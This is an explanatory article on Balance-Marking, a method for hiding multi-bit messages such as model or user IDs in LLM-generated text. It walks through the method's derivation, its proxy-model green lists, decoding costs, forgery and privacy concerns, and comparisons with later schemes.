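# Balance-Marking: multi-bit watermarks in language model text

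## How can a watermark carry a message instead of a yes or no?

Balance-Marking is a method for hiding a short message in text while a large language model writes it. The message is a string of bits that can encode the model's version, the time of writing or the user's ID number. The text reads as ordinary prose, but its word choices carry the message, which a decoding program recovers by counting. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Towards Codable Watermarking for Injecting Multi-bits Information to LLMs* at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine learning conference. They worked at Peking University, Renmin University of China, Tencent's WeChat AI and DeepSeek AI.

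Many watermarks for language models leave a hidden pattern that shows only whether a text carries the mark. Researchers usually call this a zero-bit watermark, although Wang and colleagues call it "one-bit" because the answer is yes or no. A multi-bit watermark is a pattern from which a decoder can read a message of several bits.

Text watermarks are moving into commercial products. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that future Claude models will mark their text by slightly changing how they choose words. According to Bergmann (2026), in *LLM watermarks will be everywhere soon. Here’s what you need to know*, the strength of the mark in a passage will be used to infer whether Claude helped write it, and perhaps how much. OpenAI published *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* in October in response to the EU AI Act, which requires providers to make generated text identifiable by machine.

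### From logits to words

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, which typically holds 50,000 tokens or more. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The program then draws the next token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and starts again.

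Token probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding the same number to every logit doesn't change them. Adding δ to only some of the logits multiplies the odds of those tokens against the rest by e^δ, which is about 7.4 when δ is 2.

The effect of such a nudge depends on entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread over the candidate words. A small nudge often changes which word is chosen when entropy is high and dozens of words would fit, but it has almost no effect when entropy is low and one word is nearly certain.

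### The yes-or-no mark

Balance-Marking builds on a zero-bit scheme that Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed. For each new token the scheme works as follows:

1. The model computes the logits for the next token in the usual way.
2. A hash function, which scrambles its input into a fixed but random-looking number, takes the previous token and produces a seed for a random number generator.
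3. The generator splits the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list. In the examples below, each list holds half the vocabulary.
4. The program adds the bias δ to the logit of every green token, applies softmax and draws the next token.

If the green tokens have a combined probability of 50% before step 4, a δ of 2 raises it to 88%. The effect is much smaller when one word is nearly certain. In many texts, for example, "Obama" almost always follows "Barack". If the model gives "Obama" a probability of 99% and the word is on the red list, the same bias raises the green tokens' combined probability from at most 1% to at most 7%, so the model still nearly always picks "Obama". The bias therefore changes the text mainly where several words are plausible.

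The detector does not need the language model. It hashes each token of a suspect text, rebuilds the green list for the position that follows, and checks whether the token found there is on the list. A person writing without knowledge of the lists will hit green about half the time. The detector therefore asks whether the number of hits is too high for luck. For a text of T tokens and half-vocabulary lists, it computes

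z = (hits − T/2) / √(T/4)

which is the surplus of hits measured in standard deviations. Kirchenbauer and colleagues used z = 4 as a threshold, at which the theoretical rate of false alarms is about 3 in 100,000. They then tested the scheme on OPT-1.3B, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters, with prompts from news text. Over some 500 outputs of about 200 tokens each, with δ at 2, the marked texts averaged 159.5 green tokens, and the detector caught 98.4% of them. The texts that it missed were mostly low in entropy, such as passages that the model had memorised or strings of dates and times in a fixed format.

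### Why a provider might want more

A watermark that gives only a yes or no is of limited use to a company that runs several models for millions of customers. Wang and colleagues suggest that a provider might want its text to record the model, service, request and user, so that it can trace unauthorised use. They also imagine users who want to prove that a text came from their own prompts, and a chain of models that each add an entry as they translate or polish a text. *Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once* (Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues, 2026) adds timestamps and licensing data to the list of things to record.

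Tracing users is the most contentious of these purposes. Fu and Russell (2025), in *Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem*, point out that a provider could find and close accounts that produce spam without monitoring every customer's requests. They also warn that if someone uses a model to rephrase a text to stay anonymous, the rephrased version could reveal their account.

Multi-bit watermarks for text existed before Balance-Marking, but the earlier ones that Wang and colleagues discuss are added to finished text, typically by replacing words with synonyms. The group thinks this wastes the model's abilities. Replacing a word afterwards leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged, whereas if the watermark is added during generation, the model can adapt everything that follows to the word it has just chosen.

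### The problem of a codable watermark

Wang and colleagues named the general problem codable text watermarking for LLMs (CTWL) and called their method for solving it Balance-Marking. Later papers do not always distinguish the two. *XMark* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses "CTWL" as the name of the method, whereas *SAEMark* (2025) stays closer to the original usage, with CTWL as the framework and Balance-Marking as the method within it.

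In CTWL, an encoder takes a prompt and a message m and produces a text, and a decoder must recover m from the text alone. Both use what Wang and colleagues call the message function, P_w, which assigns a probability to each possible next token given any message and any preceding text. The watermark's designer is free to choose these probabilities, which don't have to reflect good English.

The decoder looks for the message that is most probable given the text. If all messages start out equally likely, then by Bayes' theorem this is the message under which P_w gives the text the highest probability. The encoder should therefore maximize the gap between the text's probability under the true message and its highest probability under any other message. Maximizing this gap alone would produce gibberish, so Wang and colleagues also limit perplexity, a measure of how surprising the text is to a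 language model. The marked text's perplexity may exceed the unmarked text's by only a small amount.

To turn this into a rule for choosing tokens, the group uses the fact that perplexity depends only on the sum of the log probabilities that the model gives to the tokens of the text. The method of Lagrange multipliers then allows them to drop the separate limit and add this sum to the goal, with a weight that sets the rate of exchange between fluency and legibility of the message. One obstacle remains. Nobody can know which wrong message will turn out to be the best rival until the text is complete, and the encoder has to decide token by token. Wang and colleagues put the average over all messages in the rival's place. The score of a candidate token v becomes

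score(v) = log P_LLM(v) + δ × [ log P_w(v | m) − average of log P_w(v | m′) over all messages m′ ]

where P_LLM is the language model's own probability, given the prompt and the text so far. They call the first term the model logit and the bracket the message logit. The encoder adds δ times the message logit to the model logit and picks the next token from the result.

This derivation is loose in two ways. It uses an average, which pushes the text away from a typical wrong message, but the decoder can still mistake the closest wrong message for the right one. The final rule also doesn't enforce the limit on perplexity. In theory a stricter limit means a smaller δ, but in their main experiments Wang and colleagues tried fourteen values of δ between 0.5 and 4 and measured the resulting perplexity. The formula is best read as a template that shows where a message function fits into generation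 but leaves open which function to choose.

### Vanilla-Marking

The simplest choice is Vanilla-Marking, which Wang and colleagues built as a baseline. It changes the scheme of Kirchenbauer and colleagues only by including the message in the hash along with the previous token. Each message therefore has its own random green list at each position, covering about half the vocabulary. The lists for any two messages differ on about half of the tokens, which lets a decoder tell the messages apart.

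The message function gives a token the log value 1 if it is on the list for message m and 0 if it is not. Dividing by the total then turns these values into proper probabilities. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, half of them on the list, the logarithm of that total comes to 11.45. The average log probability of a token over all messages is then 0.5 − 11.45, or −10.95. These two constants make the message logit easy to work out:

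- on the list: 1 − 11.45 + 10.95 = 0.5
- off the list: 0 − 11.45 + 10.95 = −0.5

A green token's score is exactly 1 higher than the others, so multiplying by δ makes the difference δ. Softmax depends only on differences, so this has the same effect as adding δ to the green list and nothing to the rest. The derivation takes rival messages and perplexity limits into account, but it produces the same bias as the zero-bit scheme.

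The encoder can leave out the average over messages, and the decoder can leave out the total, because both vary too little to affect the outcome. Wang and colleagues checked this on 100 stretches each of human and watermarked text. For Vanilla-Marking, the average varied from token to token with a standard deviation of only 0.0005, and the logarithm of the total varied by about 0.002 across texts and messages.

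Like the zero-bit detector, the decoder counts the tokens that are on a green list. But each message has its own green list, so the decoder has to repeat the count for every possible message. It then returns the message with the highest count. Each additional bit doubles the number of possible messages, and therefore the work.

Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues proposed much the same idea at about the same time in *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023). They give each message its own secret key, run a zero-bit detector with every key, and keep the message whose key gives the most significant result.

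### Why 20 bits need a stronger signal

The highest of many counts is more likely to be large by chance than any single count. The effect can be calculated by assuming that the counts for different wrong messages are independent. In a text of 200 tokens, with lists that hold half the vocabulary, any one wrong message gets 100 hits on average by chance, with a standard deviation of √50, or 7.07. A zero-bit test at z = 4 requires 128.3 hits, rounded up to 129.

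A 20-bit message, the length used in the main experiments of Wang and colleagues, has 2^20 (1,048,576) possible values. All but one are wrong, and each wrong message could score highly by chance. About 26 of them can be expected to reach 129 hits, and the highest score among them will typically be about 134. If the true message scores 131, the zero-bit test would correctly detect the watermark, but the multi-bit decoder would probably return the wrong message.

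Those few extra hits matter more when the mark is weak. Kirchenbauer and colleagues report detection rates at z = 4 and z = 5. For 200 tokens, z = 5 requires 136 hits, just above the level of the luckiest wrong message. Raising the threshold from z = 4 to z = 5 reduced the share of texts that passed only from 98.4% to 97.8% with δ at 2, but from 76.7% to 50.4% with δ at 1. So about a quarter of the weakly marked texts had enough hits for a yes, but would have scored among or below the best wrong messages if the mark had carried 20 bits.

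The threshold has to be higher still to avoid false alarms on human text. The decoder always returns some message, even for a text that no model wrote, and the highest of a million counts will be high by chance. At a threshold of 129 hits, virtually every unmarked text of 200 tokens would appear to carry a message. Fernandez and colleagues correct for the number of messages tested. If any one message has probability p of matching the best score by luck, the probability that at least one of M messages does so is 1 − (1 − p)^M. To bring the false alarms back to 3 in 100,000 with 20-bit messages, the threshold in this example has to rise to about 146 hits. Fu and Russell call this the false detection problem and propose reserving some tokens for a yes-or-no mark and using only the others to identify the user.

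Fernandez and colleagues simulated 1,000 users, each with 100 watermarked texts averaging 149 tokens, and then added more user numbers that had no texts. Using the scheme of Kirchenbauer and colleagues with a false alarm rate of one in a million, they traced 69% of the texts to the right user. This share fell to 55% as the number of users grew a thousandfold, a loss of about five percentage points for each tenfold increase. These figures are for unedited texts.

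Longer texts make the true message easier to identify, because its hits grow in proportion to length while chance variation grows only with the square root of length. In a text of 400 tokens, the highest-scoring wrong message would hit green about 62% of the time, compared with 67% in a text of 200. But a provider cannot dictate how long an answer should be. It can raise δ, which produces more hits but makes the text less fluent, because the model more often picks a less likely word. Vanilla-Marking makes this tradeoff worse than necessary because its lists split the vocabulary in half by number of tokens, regardless of how likely they are, and one half can easily contain none of the words that fit the sentence. Balance-Marking keeps the same encoding rule and counting, but fills the list until its tokens hold about half of the probability.

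## How does Balance-Marking choose which words to favour?

A random green list can leave out the most likely words. Suppose a text so far reads "The water was", and the model gives nearly all the probability to "cold" (0.45), "warm" (0.30), "clear" (0.15) and "deep" (0.10). Vanilla-Marking, the baseline with random lists, in effect gives each token an even chance of being on the green list. One time in four, "cold" and "warm" are both left off. If "clear" and "deep" are both on the list, a bias of δ = 2 then raises their combined probability from 25% to 71%. One time in sixteen, all four words are left off, and the bias favours only words that make no sense in the sentence.

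In *WaterMod*, Park, Park and colleagues also object that a random split can exclude the most probable token and so make the text less fluent. Wang and colleagues explain the problem using their scoring formula, which adds a model logit and a message logit. A random list ensures that some tokens have a high message logit, but those tokens may all have a low model logit. Balance-Marking builds the list using token probabilities, so it almost always includes at least one plausible word.

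### Filling the list

To build the green list for a given message at a given position, the program follows these steps:

1. A hash function combines the message with the previous token to produce a seed.
2. The seed determines a random order for the whole vocabulary.
3. The program takes tokens from the front of this order and adds up their probabilities. It stops as soon as the sum reaches a threshold, σ, which Wang and colleagues set at 0.5.
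4. The tokens taken so far become the green list, and the encoder adds δ to their logits.

The random order makes the lists differ from message to message, as in Vanilla-Marking. The threshold keeps the list from consisting only of improbable tokens, because these rarely add up to half of the probability. Wang and colleagues chose 0.5 because they believe an even split makes the lists for different messages as varied as possible.

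In the example, the order "warm, clear, deep, cold" gives running sums of 0.30, 0.45 and 0.55, so the program stops after "deep" and leaves out "cold". The order "cold, deep, warm, clear" reaches 0.55 after two words. The 24 possible orders of the four words produce seven different lists. The lists also include other tokens, but these add almost nothing to the sum.

| Green list | Orders (of 24) | Combined probability |
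|---|---|---|
| cold, warm | 4 | 0.75 |
| cold, clear | 4 | 0.60 |
| cold, deep | 4 | 0.55 |
| cold, warm, clear | 2 | 0.90 |
| cold, warm, deep | 2 | 0.85 |
| cold, clear, deep | 2 | 0.70 |
| warm, clear, deep | 6 | 0.55 |

"Cold" is on the list in 18 of the 24 orders, and each of the other words is on it in 14. Every list holds at least half of the probability, and the average list holds about 66%. The excess comes from the last token added, which can push the sum well past 0.5 when its own probability is large. When the probability is spread thinly over hundreds of words, the split is close to even.

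This excess weakens the signal, because the words the model writes also appear more often on wrong messages' lists. If δ is 2 and the program has the model's exact probabilities, the word the model writes is on the true message's list 93% of the time and on a wrong message's list 67% of the time. For Vanilla-Marking, the figures are 79% and 50%. The gap is therefore slightly smaller for Balance-Marking (26 percentage points against 29), and the message is no easier to read at the same bias in this example.

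Balance-Marking's advantage over Vanilla-Marking is in the wording. Without a watermark, the model writes "cold" 45% of the time. Averaged over all possible lists, this share falls to 41% with Vanilla-Marking and rises to 49% with Balance-Marking. A provider can use this advantage to produce more fluent text, or raise δ to get a clearer message.

### Predictable words

A token with a probability above 0.5 is always on the list, because the other tokens together fall short of the threshold and the program cannot stop until it reaches the likely one. It then stops, so each of the other tokens is on the list only if it came earlier in the random order, which happens half the time.

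This protects predictable words. In the earlier example of "Barack Obama", a random list excludes "Obama" half the time, and the bias then makes it less likely. Balance-Marking puts "Obama" on the list for every message, so this cannot happen.

For the same reason, a predictable word carries no information about the message. It counts as a hit for all of the million or so possible messages, so the decoder gets information only when the model writes one of the less likely words. If the top token has a probability of 90%, that happens at most one time in ten. Wang and colleagues describe this as implicitly skipping the low-entropy parts of a text. The skipping is gradual, since a position where the top token has a probability of 55% can still carry some information, but almost none at 99%. Skipping these parts doesn't add capacity elsewhere, so a text full of set phrases, dates or quotations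 has few positions that can carry the message, however well the method protects its wording.

When one token is far more likely than the others, the list ends wherever that token falls in the random order, so it may contain 5% of the vocabulary or 95%. Under the original formula, a hit on a short list should count for more than a hit on a long one, but the decoder counts all hits equally. Wang and colleagues measured the correction this leaves out. Its standard deviation was about 0.2, where a hit is worth 1, or about a hundred times the variation for Vanilla-Marking. Counting hits is therefore a less accurate approximation for Balance-Marking, though they judged the variation small enough to ignore.

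### What the decoder has to work with

The encoder and the decoder must build identical lists, so they need identical probabilities. The encoder could take these from the generating model, which has the prompt and everything written so far, but the decoder usually has no prompt and may have only an excerpt. Wang and colleagues therefore made three changes to the method.

They dropped the prompt and calculated the probabilities from the previous ten tokens alone. The first ten tokens of a text have too little before them, so they carry no mark. The group tried windows of 5 to 20 tokens and found that very short ones weakened the watermark, while 15 or 20 tokens worked about as well as ten. A short window protects predictable words less well. If a user asks for the capital of Mongolia, the prompt makes "Ulaanbaatar" nearly certain, but the ten tokens before it in the answer may not. The list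 can then exclude the right word, and the bias makes the model less likely to choose it.

Balance-Marking also takes the probabilities for the list from a proxy model instead of the generating model. In the main experiments, the proxy was GPT-2, a public model from 2019 with 124 million parameters. The encoder still adds δ to the generating model's logits, so the proxy affects only which tokens get the bonus. The better the proxy's probabilities match those of the generating model, the closer the method comes to the ideal version. Larger proxies mostly performed better.

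Their third change reduces the number of lists. A decoder that built a separate list for each of the 1,048,576 possible 20-bit messages would need about 210 million lists for a 200-token text. The group used a second hash function to sort the messages into A = 100 classes, and put the class number in the seed instead of the message. The decoder then needs only 100 lists per position, or 20,000 for the whole text. The encoder writes only one message, so it needs one list per position either way. In tests with A between 25 and 250, larger values generally produced a better watermark, although 150 did worse than 100. Decoding took 3.0 seconds with 100 classes and 6.2 seconds with 250.

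### A problem with the hundred classes

As printed in the paper, the second hash depends only on the message. Two messages in the same class would then have the same seed, and so the same green list, at every position. Their hit counts would always be equal, however long the text, so the decoder could distinguish at most 100 messages, which is less than 7 bits. With 20-bit messages, each class would contain about 10,500 messages, and any decoder could only guess which one was right.

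Wang and colleagues' results do not fit this description. They report success rates above 95% for 20-bit messages in some settings. They also found that encoding 20 bits at once worked better than splitting a message into smaller pieces, but if only 100 messages could be distinguished, smaller pieces should work better. Their program therefore probably differs from the printed rule, unless their evaluation counted ties as successes.

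Anyone who implements the method from the paper can remove the problem by adding the previous token to the second hash's input, which would reshuffle the classes from one position to the next. Any two messages would then share a list at only about one position in a hundred, and the decoder could use the other positions to distinguish them. It would still need only 100 lists per position.

### Who can read the mark

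The decoder needs the proxy model and the hash functions, but not the model that wrote the text. A provider can therefore decide who can read its messages. If it uses a private model as the proxy, only the provider can decode them. For users who want to prove that a text is theirs, Wang and colleagues suggest a personal proxy or hash function, which an independent body similar to a patent office could manage and certify.

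The most ambitious proposal is an open protocol in which all participating providers would agree on a public proxy, such as GPT-2, and a common system for numbering models and services. Each provider would mark the output of its own private models, and anyone could identify the source of a text with a single public decoder. Each model in a chain could also add an entry by reading the existing message, combining it with its own and writing the result into the new version.

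Open decoding is less useful for tracing individual users, because an outsider who extracted a user number could not link it to a person without the provider's customer database. *QuantileMark* (2026), a later multi-bit method, assumes that the provider reads its own marks, using a secret key and access to the model.

There are still good reasons to want a public decoder. In *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models*, Fairoze, Garg and colleagues (2025) give the example of patients who want to know whether AI wrote a summary of their medical records, but don't want to send the summary to an AI company. They also argue that a court deciding whether a company's model produced a harmful text should not have to rely on that company's own detector, because the company has a conflict of interest.

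### Who can forge it

Anyone who can read an open Balance-Marking message can also write one, because the public decoder builds the green list for every message at every position. A forger can run any open model, add δ to the tokens on the list for their chosen message, and produce a text that appears to come from another company. They could also take a text written by a person and swap words until the chosen message has the highest count. Fairoze and colleagues warn that if the secret behind a watermark becomes public, attackers can spread so much marked text that no AI wrote that nobody trusts the detector. A company could also no longer disown a text by pointing out that its mark is missing. With a multi-bit mark, a forger can also choose whom to blame, down to a single customer if the message contains user numbers.

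The mark has to depend on the text around it in a way that outsiders can check but not reproduce. A secret password in the message would not help, since anyone could copy it from a genuine text into a false one. Digital signatures meet this requirement because a signer uses a secret key to compute a signature for a particular document, and anyone with the matching public key can verify it.

Fairoze and colleagues build such signatures into the text. The model first writes a block of tokens normally. The provider hashes this block, signs the hash with its secret key, and adds redundant bits so that a few errors can be corrected. The following blocks encode the signature, with one bit per block in the simplest version. For each bit, the model generates candidate blocks until one hashes to the right value, which takes two attempts on average. If the wording is too predictable to allow a choice,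 the program accepts a wrong bit and relies on the redundancy to correct it. The detector recovers the first block and the signature and uses the public key to check that they match. A forger without the secret key has to copy a stretch of genuine output to pass this check.

The drawback is that the mark breaks easily. Fairoze and colleagues guarantee detection only if the surviving text includes an unbroken stretch twice as long as a signed block and its signature together. Balance-Marking needs no such stretch because it adds up small amounts of evidence from the whole text, but its capacity is too low to make a signature practical. At ten tokens per bit, one of the densities that Wang and colleagues tested, a 300-bit signature would take 3,000 tokens. A 20-bit signature would take only 200, but a forger could find it by trying all the million or so possibilities against the public check.

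Later work has reduced the conflict between security and robustness without removing it. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) uses signatures that remain valid as long as the text stays close to the original. It adds protection against forgery to the simpler scheme it builds on, but needs a surviving stretch of text twice as long. According to *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (Milis, Sander and colleagues, 2026), no cryptographic method is yet robust, fast and publicly verifiable at the same time.

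Milis and colleagues propose a compromise for yes-or-no watermarks, in which the provider marks its text with two keys and publishes only one. Anyone can check for the public half of the mark, but a forger who works with the public detector strengthens only that half, and the provider can notice the imbalance. They also found that a detector that returns only yes or no helps forgers very little, whereas one that returns a score for each token can make forgery much easier. Wang and colleagues' open protocol reveals the equivalent of those scores and has no private half, so its decoder could not tell a well-made forgery from a genuine message.

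## What does the proxy model gain, and what does decoding cost?

Balance-Marking has to run a second language model during both generation and decoding, whereas Vanilla-Marking needs only a hash function. Wang and colleagues therefore had to show that filling the green lists by probability improves the text enough to justify the extra computation.

### The main experiment

In the experiments, OPT-1.3B continued 500 news passages, each cut to 300 tokens, for another 200 tokens. It used beam search, which keeps the four best versions of a text at each step instead of drawing one token at random. GPT-2 was the proxy model, and a larger OPT model measured the perplexity of the results. A 20-bit message takes up all 200 generated tokens at ten tokens per bit, and 100 tokens at five.

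A higher δ also raises perplexity, so success rates have to be judged alongside perplexity. The group plotted one against the other over the whole range of δ. At equal perplexity, Balance-Marking recovered more messages than Vanilla-Marking at both densities, though five tokens per bit was hard for both methods. Balance-Marking also did better with two larger models, LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B.

The group also tested whether the decoder could distinguish marked text from human text. They turned the hit counts into a probability for each message and accepted the best message only if its probability was at least 99.999%. Each hit multiplies a message's likelihood by e, so the best message must lead the runner-up by about 12 hits. This avoids the problem of the million counts, because the highest scores in an unmarked text are usually close together. No human text in their tests passed. Some marked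 texts also failed, but Balance-Marking again did better than Vanilla-Marking at equal perplexity.

Because marked texts passed this test, the program almost certainly separates messages within the hundred classes. If the roughly 10,500 messages in a class always tied, none could have a probability above 1 in 10,500, and every marked text would fail.

### How good does the proxy have to be?

Wang and colleagues tested four sizes of GPT-2 as proxies, and also OPT-1.3B as its own proxy. The table gives the share of messages recovered at three levels of perplexity and the time needed to write and read a text.

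| Proxy | Perplexity 3.2 | Perplexity 3.35 | Perplexity 3.5 | Encoding | Decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 83.1% | 91.3% | 95.3% | 9.50 s | 2.97 s |
| GPT-2 Medium (355 million) | 84.9% | 93.2% | 95.1% | 11.69 s | 3.09 s |
| GPT-2 Large (774 million) | 88.6% | 93.8% | 96.7% | 14.08 s | 3.43 s |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) | 86.4% | 93.4% | 96.0% | 16.38 s | 3.53 s |
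| OPT-1.3B itself | 91.7% | 94.8% | 96.9% | 11.05 s | 4.07 s |

The choice of proxy matters most when the mark is weak. At a perplexity of 3.2, using the generating model as its own proxy cuts the failure rate from 16.9% to 8.3%. At 3.5, the difference is only 1.6 percentage points, which could be chance in a test with 500 texts. GPT-2 Large's small lead over GPT-2 XL could also be chance, though the researchers took it as a sign that larger proxies might stop helping at some point.

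When OPT-1.3B generated the text, it was a better proxy than GPT-2 XL, which is slightly larger. Resemblance to the generating model therefore seems to matter more than a few hundred million extra parameters. But a model that acts as its own proxy has to run a second time for every token, because the proxy sees only the last ten tokens and not the prompt. This took little compute for OPT-1.3B but would take a lot for a large commercial model. Wang and colleagues suggest that a provider could make a smaller copy of its model to use as the proxy.

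Larger proxies slow encoding more than decoding. Encoding time rises by 72% and decoding time by 19% from the smallest GPT-2 to the largest. The encoder has to wait for each token before it can run the proxy for the next one, whereas the decoder has the whole text and can process many positions at once. The paper doesn't state what hardware was used, so the times are mainly useful for comparing with each other.

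A proxy must also divide text into the same tokens as the generating model, or someone has to convert its probabilities to that model's vocabulary. OPT's tokens are nearly the same as GPT-2's, but LLaMA has a different vocabulary. An open protocol with one public proxy would have this problem with almost every provider that joined.

### Gaps in the comparison

Wang and colleagues compared Balance-Marking only with Vanilla-Marking, which they had built themselves. They cite two other multi-bit schemes from the same months but didn't run either. They also didn't run a zero-bit watermark under the same conditions, so their results don't show how much fluency a provider gives up by moving from a yes-or-no mark to a 20-bit message.

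The Balance-Marking paper measures quality only by perplexity and leaves human ratings to future work. Perplexity is a poor guide to whether a text makes sense. One of the paper's prompts reports that an EgyptAir plane with 66 people on board crashed into the Mediterranean. In the Vanilla-Marking continuation the plane carries 149 passengers, and in the Balance-Marking continuation the crash site is in a city. OPT-1.3B is weak enough to make such mistakes without a watermark, but a perplexity score would not reveal them with or without one.

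The models are also old, with OPT dating from 2022 and LLaMA from early 2023. The versions tested only continue text and have not been trained further to act as assistants. That training tends to concentrate probability on fewer next words, which leaves fewer options for encoding a message.

### Why each extra bit doubles the search

Wang and colleagues timed the decoder on 210-token texts with messages of different lengths. It took about 2.4 seconds with 5, 7 or 10 bits, and 3.1 seconds with 20. Most of this time therefore goes into running the proxy and building the lists, which takes the same time for any message length. The search through all possible messages takes about 0.8 seconds at 20 bits.

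But each additional bit doubles the search time. At the same speed, the search would take 12 seconds for 24 bits, 53 minutes for 32 bits, and more than nine days for 40 bits. At 40 bits, the decoder would also have to store a trillion counts. Wang and colleagues call decoding at that length "exceedingly difficult".

Cutting the message into pieces makes decoding faster. If a 20-bit message is cut into four pieces of 5 bits, each piece has 32 possible values, so the decoder needs 128 counts instead of about a million. But this makes the watermark less reliable, because the decoder has to get all four pieces right. If it decodes each piece correctly 95% of the time, it recovers the whole message only about 81% of the time. A short piece is also more likely to fall entirely on a predictable passage, such as a quotation.

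### Timings from another group

In *Provably Robust Multi-bit Watermarking for AI-generated Text*, Qu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) ran a scheme they call "Wang et al.", citing the ICLR paper on codable watermarking. They describe it as a random green list seeded by the message and mention no proxy model. This description fits Vanilla-Marking, so their figures show what an exhaustive search requires but probably don't measure the advantage of Balance-Marking.

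They used LLaMA-2-7B to continue Wikipedia passages for 200 tokens, always taking the highest-scoring token. They set δ to 6, which multiplies the odds of green tokens by about 400 and is well above the highest value that Wang and colleagues tried. The match rate (the share of texts whose whole message was decoded correctly) was 98.4% at 20 bits and 97.2% at 24. On a server with 80 Xeon CPUs and four V100 graphics processors, decoding a text took 3.14 seconds at 20 bits and 35.5 seconds at 24. They didn't run the full test at 32 bits but estimated that decoding would take 8,300 seconds, or 2.3 hours.

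*Look It Up* (Janas, Morawiecki and Pieprzyk, 2026) repeats these figures from Qu and colleagues without retesting the scheme. One of its tables lists the match rate at 24 bits as 98.8%, which is the figure for 16 bits, while another table has the correct 97.2%. The paper also describes the 2.3 hours as an experimental result, although it is an estimate.

### Giving each token one part of the message

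Yoo, Ahn and Kwak (2024), in *Advancing Beyond Identification*, avoid the search by having each token encode only one part of the message. Their method, often called MPAC, typically uses 2-bit parts. A hash of the previous token determines which part the next token encodes. The encoder then splits the vocabulary into four groups, one for each value the part can have, and adds the bias to the group that matches the part's value in the message. For each part, the decoder checks which group's tokens appear most often. In tests by Qu and colleagues, decoding took a hundredth of a second, even for 32-bit messages.

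The tradeoff is lower reliability. At 20 bits, the method got 90.8% of the individual bits right but recovered the whole message from only 49.2% of texts. Qu and colleagues traced the errors to parts of the message that had very few tokens, or none, which forces the decoder to guess. The split is uneven because some words are far more common than others. "The" alone makes up 3.4% of the tokens in a large collection of web text. If a message has 32 parts, an even share would be 3.1%, so whichever part is assigned the tokens after "the" gets about twice its share, leaving less for the others.

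Qu and colleagues use fewer and larger parts, which they call segments. Simply enlarging the parts would not work in MPAC, because a part of 8 bits would split the vocabulary into 256 groups and leave the model only a tiny choice of words. They instead include the segment's value in the hash, as Vanilla-Marking does with the whole message, so the green list always holds half the vocabulary. A 20-bit message is written as follows:

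1. The program cuts the message into four segments of 5 bits.
2. A Reed–Solomon code, a standard method of error correction, adds two further segments computed from the first four. If any one of the six is later misread, the decoder can repair it.
3. At each position, the previous token determines which segment to write. The program uses a table that gives every segment a similar share of common words.
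4. A hash of the previous token, the segment's value and a secret key produces the green list, and the encoder adds δ as usual.

The decoder tries 32 values for each of six segments, so it needs 192 counts instead of a million. Its match rate was 97.6%, compared with 49.2% for Yoo and colleagues' method and 98.4% for the exhaustive search, and decoding took 0.1 seconds. At 32 bits, the match rate was still 94.0% and decoding took 0.6 seconds.

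With error correction, the text has to carry 30 bits to deliver 20. Using four extra segments instead of two let the decoder repair two errors, but it left fewer tokens for each segment, which lowered the match rate to 95.6%.

Qu and colleagues also prove how much editing a text can withstand. Each green list depends on one previous token, so inserting, deleting or replacing a token breaks at most two pairs of neighbours and creates at most two new ones. From the number of hits in each segment of a text, they calculate how many such edits it can withstand before the risk of reading the wrong message exceeds 1 in 1,000. Texts carrying 20 bits in 200 tokens can withstand 17 edits on average. The proof assumes that the editor doesn't know the secret key and so cannot pick out green tokens to remove. It also doesn't cover a paraphrase that changes half the words.

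This design does not require random green lists. A provider could use segments to keep decoding fast, and protect the wording by adding tokens to each green list until they hold half of the proxy model's probability. Qu and colleagues did not test this combination.

### Looking the message up in a table

Janas and colleagues still compare the text with every possible message, but each comparison takes very little computation. They first use a secret random matrix to turn each message into a codeword, a longer string of 127 or 200 bits. With 24-bit messages and 200-bit codewords, any two codewords differ in at least 62 positions, so the nearest codeword is still the right one when up to 30 bits are wrong.

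Each token carries one bit of the codeword. The key and the previous token determine how the vocabulary is split into two halves, and the bit decides which half gets the bias. The decoder checks which half each token belongs to, which gives a string of bits, and then finds the closest codeword in a stored table. It compares this one string with 16.8 million entries in a fraction of a second, without consulting green lists for each candidate message.

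The table below shows match rates for 200-token texts from LLaMA-2-7B, all with δ = 6. The experiment in the last row ran on newer hardware, so its time is not strictly comparable with the others.

| Scheme | 16 bits | 20 bits | 24 bits | 32 bits | Time to read 24 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fernandez and colleagues | 99.6% | 99.2% | 98.0% | not run | 110 s |
| Wang and colleagues | 98.8% | 98.4% | 97.2% | not run | 35.5 s |
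| Yoo and colleagues | 73.6% | 49.2% | 30.4% | 8.4% | 0.01 s |
| Qu and colleagues | 98.0% | 97.6% | 96.0% | 94.0% | 0.18 s |
| Janas and colleagues | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.8% | not run | 0.08 s |

The codebook limits message length because its table takes 256 MB for 24-bit messages and 64 GB for 32-bit ones, and the search grows at the same rate. Janas and colleagues suggest putting two 16-bit messages in a 256-token text instead. They also tried a standard error-correcting code that needs no table, and it recovered 91.1% of 32-bit messages.

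The method also depends on token order, because one missing token shifts every later bit. The group therefore recommends measuring closeness by the number of insertions, deletions and replacements that separate two strings, which tolerates such shifts. Even unedited text can lose its alignment, because splitting it into tokens again doesn't always recover the original ones. For LLaMA-2-7B, this affects about a third of 200-token texts. The encoder checks for this after every token and picks another if the token count would change, which adds about 1% to the generation time.

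Assistant models were harder to mark. With 24 bits in 127 tokens, the recommended version recovered 97.5% of messages from LLaMA-2-7B but only 61.6% from the instruction-trained version of Llama 3.2 3B. With 200 tokens, recovery from the Llama 3.2 model rose to 90.6%. Janas and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the models' certainty about the next word, which even a bias of 6 often fails to overcome. Balance-Marking would face the same problem, so it would probably perform worse on the assistants most people use than it did on OPT and LLaMA.

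### Does a strong bias spoil the text?

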